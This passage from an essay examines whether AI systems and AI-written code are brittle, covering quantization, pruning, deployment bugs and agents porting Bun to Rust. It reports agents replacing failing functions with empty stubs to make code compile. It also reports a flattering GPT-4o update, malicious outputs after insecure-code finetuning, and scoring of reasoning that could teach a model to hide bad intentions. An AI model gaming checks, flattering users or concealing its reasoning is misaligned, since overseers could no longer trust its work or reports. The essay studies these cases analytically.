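- **Tools for agents.** An agent is a model that carries out tasks by using other programs. People have to write the software that lets it open files, run code or search the web, and that stops it from doing things it shouldn't.

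Most companies keep this code private, so outsiders can't count it. But suppose a company has written five million lines for these jobs, more than 600 times the length of Karpathy's chatbot program. At 40 bytes per line, that is 200 megabytes, or a ten-thousandth of the two terabytes of weights. It is also about a sixth of the code in Linux, so the true figure could be several times higher without making the program larger than ones people already maintain.

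The advantage of large models over small ones doesn't come from more code either. After four hours of training, Karpathy's chatbot solved about 9 percent of the problems in a standard programming test and 5 percent in a test of school mathematics. According to Willison, 12 hours of training produces a somewhat better model. The improvement comes from a larger network and more computing, with nearly the same code. Models that do far better on these tests also need better data and more elaborate training. Some of that takes extra code, but far less than a programmer would need to write the mathematics and programming knowledge as rules.

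A general AI probably does not need an enormous program if it can be a trained network, but nobody has proved that it can. If lifelong learning or long-term memory needed large amounts of hand-written code, Carmack's estimate would be much too low. Kurzweil's estimate would be less affected, because human brains have both abilities and the genome contains whatever instructions those abilities require.

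People also wrote most of what a language model learns from. GPT-3's training used about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is over a trillion characters, or about as much text as 30 billion lines of code. But people wrote this text as news articles, novels and forum posts, mostly for other people to read, and they didn't have to agree on an interface or avoid contradicting one another. If two web pages contradict each other about vampires, both can go into the training data and the training code will still run, whereas the Cyc team had to keep such contradictions apart by hand.

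## Are trained networks, and the code around them, less brittle?

Kurzweil expected self-organising methods to produce complexity without the brittleness of hand-written programs. Researchers can test this by damaging trained networks and measuring what they can still do, much as others tested ordinary code.

### Rounding the weights and removing layers

To save memory, developers routinely take a network trained with weights of 16 bits or more and round each weight to fit into fewer bits. This step, called quantization, makes the weights less precise. An 8-bit weight can have 256 different values, a 4-bit weight 16, and a 2-bit weight only four.

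In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) made 76 rounded versions of models from five families and ran over 800 tests on them. The table gives their results for Qwen3, Alibaba's family of models. Each figure is the share of the original model's score that the rounded version kept, after subtracting the score expected from guessing.

| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
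|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 101% | 101% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 71% | 81% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| 3 | 31% | 44% | 72% | 81% | 88% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Rounding to 8 bits alters nearly every weight, yet it didn't measurably hurt performance here. A program with every character slightly altered wouldn't run. The larger networks also tolerated more rounding, which is the opposite of what the brittleness argument predicts. Zhou and colleagues found that each layer can shrink, preserve or amplify the errors it receives, and that larger networks amplify them less. But when the weights were rounded to 2 bits, networks of every size did little better than guessing.

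The exceptions are more worrying than the average loss of accuracy. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that rounding to 8 or 4 bits usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 percent, but that one model lost 17 percent on one test at 8 bits. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a model with 70 billion weights whose accuracy fell from 94.8 to 11.2 percent at 8 bits. A related model's accuracy fell from 95.3 to 65.1 percent at 8 bits but only to 92.1 percent at 4. Rounding to 8 bits is finer than rounding to 4 and should do less harm, so the 8-bit method probably suited these models badly.

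Damage can also appear in behavior that developers don't test. According to *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), rounding to 4 bits lowered accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions by between 0 and 19.7 percent, and neither a model's size nor extra medical training predicted the loss. Qwen2.5-7B was among the models that kept their accuracy best, but it had the largest drop in how often it refused harmful medical requests (17.8 percent), which a test of medical knowledge alone would not have shown.

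When parts of a network are removed, its performance similarly drops a little at first and then collapses. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) reports that Llama 3 70B kept about 95 percent of its performance after losing a fifth of its weights and 91 percent after losing 30 percent, though these figures come from the inventors of the method tested. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), models for mathematics and programming declined faster once they had lost more than 15 to 20 percent, and also began failing to end their answers properly.

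Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, looked for the reason by removing layers one at a time. For each layer, they worked out which answer to a multiple-choice question the network would have given if it had stopped there. Llama 3 8B would have given a wrong answer until about layer 18 of 32, when it abruptly switched to the right one. Removing layers after the switch did little harm, but removing enough of the earlier ones prevented the switch, and further training did not restore it. Qwen3-4B switches only at layer 30 of 36, so fewer of its layers could be removed without much harm, and its performance collapsed sooner.

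Lanier complained that software breaks before it bends. The performance of these networks declines gradually before they fail, but the decline gives little warning of how close they are to failing.

### A few weights that matter enormously

A network with billions of weights can still depend on one of them. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, and a perplexity of 6 means that it does as badly as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that resetting one of LLaMA2-13B's 13 billion weights raised the model's perplexity from 5.9 to 83,224, whereas picking at random from its 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000.

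Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed that such weights exist in several models. When they set to zero a few weights that an earlier team had identified, the perplexity of OLMo-7B rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Its score on a multiple-choice science test fell much less, from 73.3 to 60.5 percent, so anyone relying on that test would have badly underestimated the damage. In five other models, removing weights chosen only for being large had no measurable effect. The critical weights are therefore hard to find by size alone, and these experiments don't show that every network has them.

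Random damage rarely hits a critical weight. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit at a time, as a hardware fault can, in three language models answering questions from 13 tests. Accuracy averaged over the three models fell by at most about 5 percentage points on any test.

The effect of a bit flip depends heavily on which bit it is. The usual 16-bit number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. Flipping the last digit bit turns 0.5 into about 0.5005, but flipping the top exponent bit turns it into 32,768. In one test, errors in that exponent bit reduced accuracy to 63 percent, while errors in any other bit left it at 80 percent or more. Errors in the last three or four layers also did more harm, because few layers remained to correct them. Langdon found a similar pattern in ordinary programs.

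Temporary errors of this kind can be caught with fairly little delay. Huang and colleagues had a model produce the first token of its answer twice and start again if the two tokens differed. This caught 82 percent of the harmful errors and made users wait about 3 percent longer for the first token. It would not catch a permanently damaged weight that spoiled both attempts in the same way.

Even a low rate of disaster can be too high. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a very small language model, in which 3 in every 10,000 bits were flipped at random, or roughly 200,000 bits per trial. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. The researchers traced some of these disasters to single bits. As with rare bugs in Linux, an attacker who can alter the memory can look for those bits instead of relying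 on luck.

### Small changes to the question or the training

An ordinary program may crash when it receives garbled input, as a quarter or more of the UNIX utilities did. A language model almost always produces an answer, so its failures are harder to notice. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems. A remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, which a person would ignore, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. However, doubling a low error rate still leaves most answers right. The researchers had also searched for sentences that caused errors, so the result is better evidence about what an attacker could do than about everyday use.

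Change brittleness is the more serious problem for trained networks. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that several training changes had each looked beneficial but had probably done harm in combination. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

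In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) report an even less expected regression. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplies code with security holes without telling the user. Afterwards, about a fifth of the model's answers to selected questions unrelated to programming were malicious or alarming, including some saying that AIs should enslave people. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class.

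Networks tolerate random damage to their weights much better than programs tolerate random edits. But deliberate changes to a network, which are the kind developers mostly want to make, can still have effects far from where they were intended.

### Can anyone engineer a system without parts?

Eerke Boiten argues in *Does current AI represent a dead end* that no improvement in these measurements would be enough. Boiten is a professor of cyber security who spent his first twenty years of research on formal methods. He says engineers manage large systems through compositionality, which means they can understand the whole from what its parts mean and how the parts fit together. For example, they can specify, test and reuse the tax module of a payroll program on its own, but a neural network has no comparable parts.

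He draws several conclusions from this:

- Nobody can build a network piece by piece or test its pieces separately, so developers can only test the finished system.
- The possible inputs are far too many to try, and one correct answer doesn't show that a system with random outputs will answer correctly next time.
- Programmers can measure how much of a program their tests have run. That figure means nothing for a network that uses all its weights for every answer.
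- Retraining to fix one error can introduce others anywhere, and developers may not discover them.

Boiten concludes that using these systems for anything serious is irresponsible. He makes exceptions for limited jobs where something else can reliably catch the errors, and for fields such as weather forecasting where people never expected certainty.

His point about repairs has good support. The GPT-4o update and the insecure-code experiment both fit it, and Subramanian and colleagues found that changing even the most important weights doesn't work as a way to repair a model. When they retrained 4,096 weights they had identified as critical in OLMo-1B, the model's score on the science test fell from 61 percent to about 26 percent, which is close to chance. Retraining the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised the score from 61 to 64 percent.

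But Boiten goes too far when he says regression testing is impossible. Developers can keep thousands of old questions and ask them again after every change. They just can't tell which questions a change is likely to affect, whereas a programmer who edits the tax module knows to run the tax tests first.

*On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, a plan of work by the AI company Conjecture, makes a similar complaint. It retells a story from an unnamed user of the forum Hacker News who claimed to have worked at Oracle. In Conjecture's retelling, Oracle's database consists of millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands, with thousands of settings that affect one another. After changing a single line, programmers run millions of tests for days, find that thousands fail, and adjust the settings until they pass. Conjecture considers AI development worse,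 since Oracle's programmers can at least test small pieces of the code.

An anonymous, secondhand anecdote is poor evidence about Oracle. If it's accurate, it also partly supports the other side. Companies have relied on that database for decades, so a large enough set of tests can apparently keep even a terrible codebase in use.

Conjecture's more important argument is that developers can make a neural network more capable by adding data and computing power, without understanding it any better. In ordinary software, a team that adds features faster than it can understand their effects eventually gets stuck, which the company calls software senescence. Conjecture's account of neural networks is close to the opposite of Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, in which projects collapse under their own complexity. If Conjecture is right, brittleness would make a general AI harder to trust but not harder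 to build.

### Looking inside and counting failures

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. Their work partly answers Boiten's claim that nothing inside a network corresponds meaningfully to what it does. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how one of the company's Claude models completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal pattern that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

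*SCALPEL* (2026) describes a method for removing one ability from a network. In six models from different makers, the method reduced commonsense reasoning and left general language ability almost unchanged. That would hardly be possible if every ability were spread evenly over all the weights.

Despite these results, parts of a trained network are still far less reusable than a tax module. An engineer who reuses a module needs to know what it will do for every permitted input, and no interpretability method can yet show that for a large network. The Anthropic team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and removing an ability from a network is easier than guaranteeing that it will work.

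Statistics gives a stronger answer to Boiten's claim that testing covers only a drop in the ocean. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of the questions that people ask it, and testers draw *n* questions at random from real use. The chance that it passes them all is

(1 − p)^n

A system with a failure rate *p* of 3/*n* has about a 5 percent chance of passing all of *n* random tests. So a system that passes 3,000 random tests without a failure very probably fails less than once in 1,000 questions. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many questions are possible, just as a pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a larger country. The method also works when outputs are random, because each test samples the system's randomness along with the questions.

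The method has two serious limits. The test questions have to resemble future ones, which they won't if users find new purposes for the system or attackers choose the questions. Very low failure rates also take too long to establish. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The second limit applies to ordinary software too, so aviation authorities also rely on specifications, reviews and separate tests of the parts. Boiten is right that we can't get the same evidence for a network.

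Statistical testing is therefore good enough for a system that drafts letters, and perhaps for one whose work a person or a proof checker will examine. It can't justify giving a network sole control where one mistake would be catastrophic.

### Changing anything changes everything

A network needs ordinary code to prepare its data, train it and deliver its answers. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the problems this causes in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Technical debt is the extra work that programmers create for later when they take shortcuts to finish sooner. They thought that learning systems accumulate it especially fast, because these systems have all the usual problems of code plus some of their own. They estimated that at least 95 percent of the code in a mature system might be "glue code", which connects the learning code to everything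 else.

Their best-known principle is that "changing anything changes everything". For example, a program might predict demand for electricity from two thermometers that normally agree, and training could give each reading a weight of 1.5. If somebody removes the second thermometer, the temperature's effect on the prediction halves, and the weight for the first is wrong although nobody changed it. Retraining would have to raise it to 3. Repairing a thermometer can also make predictions worse. If the second had always read 2 degrees too low, training would have allowed for that, and correcting it would make every prediction 3 units too high.

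Information hiding can't prevent this, because the weights depend on the values that pass through the interface. The module that reads the thermometer can keep its interface the same and still break the prediction. The usual remedy is to retrain the network and test it again, which works but turns a small repair into a large job.

### Training runs that stop every three hours

Training a large network also depends on thousands of machines working together. In 2024, Meta reported that a training run for its Llama 3 models, using 16,384 graphics processors, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 percent of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults and about 13 percent to software bugs.

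The individual parts were quite reliable. The processors averaged nearly six years of combined running time per interruption. But they have to exchange results at every step, so one failure stops them all. This is close to the simplest model of brittleness, in which a system fails whenever any part does.

Runs survive because the training code can restart from the last saved copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. If saving takes *c* minutes, a failure occurs every *M* minutes on average, and the code saves every *T* minutes, then the fraction of time lost is about

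c/T + T/(2M)

The first part is the time spent saving, and the second is the work the machines have to repeat, which averages half an interval per failure. The loss is smallest, at √(2c/M), when *T* is √(2cM). If a save takes one minute and failures come every 186 minutes, as they did for Meta, the best interval is about 19 minutes and the loss is 10 percent. With ten times as many processors and the same failure rate for each, the loss would be 33 percent. Cutting the save time to five seconds would lower it to about 9 percent.

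The formula leaves out the time needed to find the broken machine and restart. Even so, Meta's run was productive more than 90 percent of the time, and only three interruptions needed much manual work. In 2025, ByteDance reported 97 percent for a three-month run on 9,600 graphics processors. Failures become more frequent as runs get larger, but engineers have so far limited the time lost to them.

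Checkpoints don't protect against a bug that lets the run continue. In 2025, a team at the AI company Hugging Face was training a small model, SmolLM3, on about 11 trillion tokens. After one trillion, the team noticed that the model was performing worse than an older, smaller model had at the same stage. The team had divided the network between several processors, and a mistake gave the parts the same random starting weights instead of different ones. The network had partly made up for the fault as it learned, which is why nobody noticed sooner. The fix was tiny, but the team had to restart training from the beginning.

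### Three bugs at Anthropic

Bugs in the code that serves a trained network can make its answers worse without changing any of its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such bugs, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 percent of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work between servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too, so some people had constant trouble while others had none.

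The second came from a wrong setting that engineers installed on 25 August. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word, and some generated programs contained obvious errors. Engineers removed the setting on 2 September.

The third had a longer history:

1. The servers calculated the probability of each possible next token in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some of the steps to 32 bits. The two calculations could disagree about which token was most probable, and the best token sometimes disappeared from the list.
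2. In December 2024, engineers noticed one form of this problem and added a workaround.
3. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. For some combinations of settings, this method returned completely wrong results.

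The last bug appeared or disappeared depending on which other operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. They eventually replaced the fast method with an exact one, and found that it no longer slowed the system down much.

Anthropic had run its usual tests and tried changes on small groups first, and it gives several reasons why these precautions failed. The bugs had different symptoms on different kinds of hardware, so users' complaints didn't point to one cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The tests were also too noisy. Claude often recovered well from isolated mistakes, which helped to hide the faults in the code, just as masking hides bugs in ordinary programs.

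A rough calculation shows how random variation in test scores can hide a routing error. If a model normally gets 90 percent of 1,000 test questions right, chance alone typically moves its score up or down by about 1 point. If 0.8 percent of the questions go to the wrong server and all of those answers are wrong, the score falls by only 0.7 points. To detect that drop at the usual level of confidence, testers would need more than 13,000 questions before the misrouting began and as many after. They would also have to run the test on the servers that real users reach, which Anthropic afterwards promised to do continuously.

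All three bugs were ordinary software faults that engineers could fix by correcting the routing or reverting to earlier code. Someone who asked the same question again the next week would have got an answer of normal quality.

### When the mistake gets into the weights

Errors in the set-up of tests and training can have more lasting effects. In 2026, misconfigured test environments let AI models reach real computer systems outside the tests. In April of that year, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error in training Claude Mythos Preview had given the scoring code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 percent of the training episodes that used rewards. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6. Developers try not to reward or punish the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because they want to be able to read it for signs of bad intentions. A model that scores better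 for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide those signs.

Nobody knows how much difference this made to either model. The maintainers of a payroll program could correct the faulty line, rerun the calculation and compare the results. But correcting the scoring code doesn't change the weights it has already helped to set, and the only sure way to remove the error's influence is to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the error.

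## Can AI systems build and maintain large codebases themselves?

Lanier wrote in 2000 that people had shown no sign of being able to write the software that would start machines designing their successors. AI companies now use their models to write much of the code for the next ones. Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged (accepted into its codebase) in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Google said in October 2024, when language models were much worse at programming, that AI generated over a quarter of its new code. Both companies reported these figures themselves, and both sell AI to programmers.

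AI's share of the lines can also overstate its share of the work. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines as human-written code to do the same job, 80 percent of the lines is two thirds of the work, not counting the work of deciding what to write. Still, these models do a good part of the programming for their successors, which is more than Lanier expected.

He also argued that programs get more brittle as they grow and as programmers patch them. To test that, we need cases where AI systems wrote a large program or had to keep changing one.

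### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release each piece of memory when the program has finished with it. If they forget, the program slowly fills the computer's memory, and if they release a piece too early, the program may crash. Another language, Rust, releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use memory after releasing it. Sumner thought three engineers who knew Bun well would need about a year to rewrite its 535,496 lines in Rust, which he couldn't afford.

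Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he did it with AI agents in 11 days that May. He has an interest in the result, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5. He was the only engineer on the job. He set up about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which some agents did a task and others criticised the result:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. Agents also worked out how long the program needs to keep each piece of data.
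2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. At the busiest times, 64 agents were working at once and writing about 1,300 lines a minute. None of this code worked yet.
3. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents divided them up and fixed them.
4. The agents ran Bun's existing tests and worked through the failures. Within two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.
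5. On 14 May, when every test passed on all six kinds of machine that Bun supports, Sumner merged the new code.

The computing would have cost about 165,000 dollars at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner's estimate for translating the code by hand works out at about 700 lines per engineer per working day. That is fast even for a translation, so he probably didn't exaggerate the labour saved.

The tests did most of the checking. Bun's programmers had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig version and the Rust version. They make over a million checks on each kind of machine, and Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any. Two reviewing agents also read each piece of code before it went in. They saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. One noticed that some code for closing a connection,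 which the compiler had accepted, released memory that another library was still using and would then release again.

The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get everything to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Others wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He then instructed the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. This slightly supports Lanier's guess that nonhuman programmers would take shortcuts too, though the agents' behavior was much easier to correct than the habits of a large human team.

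### Why a port is the easy case

Most large software projects fail because of their requirements, and a port leaves few of those to decide. An agent porting Bun could find out how it should handle a strange file name by reading the old code or running it. The FBI's contractor had no such reference for the Virtual Case File.

The old program also supplied the design. Sumner asked for Rust code that looked like a mechanical translation, with the same architecture, so an agent could work on one file without having to invent a way for 1,448 files to fit together. The trouble came with the main change to that architecture. Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 separately compiled parts, but some of the old code had circular dependencies that prevented this. Untangling them took further workflows, and the 16,000 errors appeared afterwards.

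The port was mostly accidental work in Brooks's terms, so it is weak evidence that agents can design a large program. It is much better evidence against the idea that a large program becomes impossible to change, because Sumner replaced nearly every line his team had written in Zig and had a working program less than two weeks later.

### What broke afterwards

By July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, a programmer can write a line that does something and checks the result:

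```
assert(add_file_to_list(file) == expected)
```

Zig always runs the code inside an `assert`'s brackets. The agents translated `assert` into a Rust command that looks equivalent, but the Rust compiler keeps that line only in the programmers' own version, which worked correctly, and removes it from the version users get. In the users' version, the file was therefore never added to the list, and a feature that updates web pages while programmers edit them sometimes stopped working.

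Another regression resembles the Cloudflare outage. An agent used 64 as a placeholder for a block size that should have been 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was enough for the tests but too few for some real projects.

The 11 days also don't include a lot of the work. Version 1.4, the first release to include the port, came out in August, about fourteen weeks after the merge. Between the merge and the release, the team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and tested the file-reading code on 100 billion artificial inputs, which led to about 15 more fixes.

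Bun 1.4.1, released two weeks later, included at least 15 fixes for regressions in 1.4.0, according to its release notes. One regression had caused downloads with a time limit of four seconds or less to time out too early. It is unclear from the notes how many of the regressions came from the port, and 1.4 also included many other changes. The next release fixed two regressions introduced in 1.4.1, one of which had stopped some programs from loading at all. These regressions show that Bun still has change brittleness.

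The Rust version of Bun seems more reliable in the way Sumner wanted. He says version 1.4 fixes 128 bugs that he could reproduce in the last Zig version. Prisma, a company that uses Bun, ran the same memory test on both. The Zig version exceeded a limit of 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds. The Rust version ran for 4,096 rounds and peaked at about 118 megabytes.

### A compiler with no old code

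In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 AI agents had written a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

The agents had no old code to translate, but they had a very clear target. C has a published standard, textbooks on building compilers for it, and decades of tests. Carlini could also use GCC, an established C compiler, to find mistakes. When all the agents got stuck on the same bug in the kernel, he had GCC compile most of the files and their compiler the rest, so that each agent could look for faults in different files. Few people building something new have a finished version to compare it with.

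Carlini couldn't get the agents to remove some of the compiler's limits. The compiler needed GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on a PC, and the programs it produced ran slowly. He also wrote that new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked. This is the change brittleness Lanier described, in a program less than a three-hundredth the size of Linux. But Carlini used Claude Opus 4.6, and Sumner used a considerably stronger model three months later.

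Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports that Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI has automated implementation.

Carlini's agents cost about 20 cents per line, and Sumner's cost about 16 cents per line for the million lines they added. If cost always rose faster than size, the larger project should have cost more per line. This is only weak evidence, because a translation is easier than a new program and the projects used different models. But neither project shows any sign of costs rising as the square of size.

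### Extending the same program again and again

A program that works may still be hard to change. Researchers measure this by asking an agent to extend a program, then extend the result, and so on.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 36 programming problems that grow over three to eight rounds. In one, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. In later rounds, the tool must also handle two more programming languages, then find patterns in a program's structure, then make automatic corrections, and finally handle three further languages. An agent that puts Python-specific code throughout the first version has to rewrite much of it later. The agents knew what each version should do but never saw the tests or the plans for later rounds. They started each round with the code from the previous one but no other memory of it.

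None of the 15 models completed a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed the tests of the main features in 67 percent of rounds, all tests of the new work in 28 percent, and all tests, including those from earlier rounds, in 15 percent. The last measure is strict, because an early mistake left unrepaired makes every later round fail.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how complexity builds up. They gave each function (a named piece of a program) a weight

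C × √n

where n is its number of lines and C is the number of independent paths through it, which goes up by one with each `if`. They called the share of the total weight that lies in functions with C above 10 the program's erosion. Suppose a program has nine functions with 4 lines and 2 paths each, and one with 100 lines and 20 paths. The small functions weigh 4 each and the large one weighs 200, so the erosion is 200/236, or 85 percent. Erosion rises when a programmer keeps adding special cases to one function instead of dividing up the work. In one solution to the search problem, a single function had grown to 117 lines by the last round.

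Erosion rose during 77 percent of the runs, and verbosity, the share of redundant or duplicated lines, rose during 75.5 percent. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 open-source projects, and it got worse faster. Asking the agents for clean code improved their initial code but didn't slow its decline.

Newer models were not always better:

| Model | Rounds passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
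|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 76% | 48% |

OpenAI's models improved a lot and Anthropic's got slightly worse, so erosion doesn't look inevitable when AI writes the code. Both companies have since released stronger models.

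### Is it the mess or the mistakes?

Erosion matters only if it makes later work harder. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this more directly. The study used 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The tasks and tests were the same both times, so any consistent difference had to come from the code the agent started with.

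Over 1,996 comparisons, agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own work. If everything from the earlier tasks also had to work, their success rate fell from 33.6 to 19.6 percent. Pan and colleagues then separated the cases in which the agent's earlier code was already failing tests from those in which it was not:

| Agent's earlier code | Comparisons | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
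|---|---|---|---|
| Already failing earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passing all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When their earlier code was correct, agents did at least as well with it as with the developers' code. Their worse results came from earlier mistakes that nobody had fixed. In one case, an agent split a file into lines incorrectly, then reused the same faulty method in the next task.

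This is encouraging for maintenance by AI, because developers can detect failing tests automatically but have no reliable test for bad design. The agents in this experiment couldn't see the tests they were failing, and nobody asked them to repair old faults. Sumner's agents, by contrast, got a list of failures and worked on it until it was empty.

These results make erosion look less serious, though they don't contradict those of Orlanski and colleagues. But Pan and colleagues used small projects designed by human developers, with a median length of 1,744 lines. The typical change in the original history was 17 lines long, and three such changes may be too few to spoil a design. Naur's compiler became useless only after about ten years of additions. We can't infer much from either experiment about a million-line program after a thousand changes by agents.

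If each of those changes has a chance *p* of leaving the rest of the program intact, and nobody repairs any damage, the program survives 1,000 changes with a chance of p^1,000. For an even chance of survival, *p* has to be about 0.9993, which means about one harmful change in 1,400. No agent in these experiments comes close to that, but neither do human programmers. They manage by testing each change and fixing or rejecting the bad ones, which is only as reliable as the tests.

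### What a passing test leaves out

Suppose two payroll programs pay time and a half after 40 hours. One states the limit in a single place, and the other repeats it in twelve. Both pass the same tests, because the tests check only today's results. The difference matters only when something changes. If the law lowers the limit to 38, a programmer has to edit one line in the first program, but find and edit all twelve in the second.

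Most published scores for AI programmers come from tests of this kind. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known collection, has 500 real problems from Python projects. A model solves a problem if its fix makes certain tests pass without breaking others. The model starts each problem with the developers' own code, so it never has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions.

The tests can also be wrong about the behaviour they do check. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in the collection that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of these (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole collection) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would make their scores too high. It concluded that the collection no longer measured programming ability well.

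Relying on tests causes worse problems for maintenance than for rankings. An agent that works until the tests pass will change a correct program to satisfy a faulty test, and passing the tests doesn't require it to remove eleven unnecessary copies of a number. Good human programmers sometimes remove such copies without being asked, because they expect to change the program themselves later.

### More code, but not as much more software

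Benchmarks can't show what happens when whole companies use these tools. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that 802 developers produced 2.09 times as many merge requests (proposed changes to a codebase) with AI. The revert rate, the share of changes later undone, stayed flat.

A flat revert rate is good news, because careless work would probably have raised it. But if people make twice as many changes and revert the same share, they also revert twice as many. The rate also misses the problems that Orlanski and colleagues measured, since people don't revert a working change just because it duplicates code.

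Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match. One explanation is Brooks's limit on what tools can save. If writing code had been about 36 percent of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30 percent. The rest of the work would be jobs such as deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing other people's changes. The calculation is rough, because more activity isn't the same as faster work, and some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases.

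Review is the most obvious bottleneck. If a company's programmers spent 30 percent of their time reading one another's changes, and the number of changes went up 2.09 times, reading them all would take 63 percent of their time. They could read less carefully, or let changes wait, as the maintainers of Linux have had to. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 3,400 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, to read the million lines that Sumner's agents added. Sumner read a lot of the code himself but could not have read all of it before he merged it.

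Sumner's solution was to have agents review the code too. This works well if the reviewers make different mistakes from the author. If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of bugs independently, 9 percent get past both, but if they miss the same bugs, 30 percent do. Sumner's reviewers and authors were copies of the same model. Their different instructions probably helped, but the misleading `assert` got past all of them. Human teams also made some of the same mistakes as each other when researchers asked them to write separate versions of a program.

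### Who understands code that nobody wrote?

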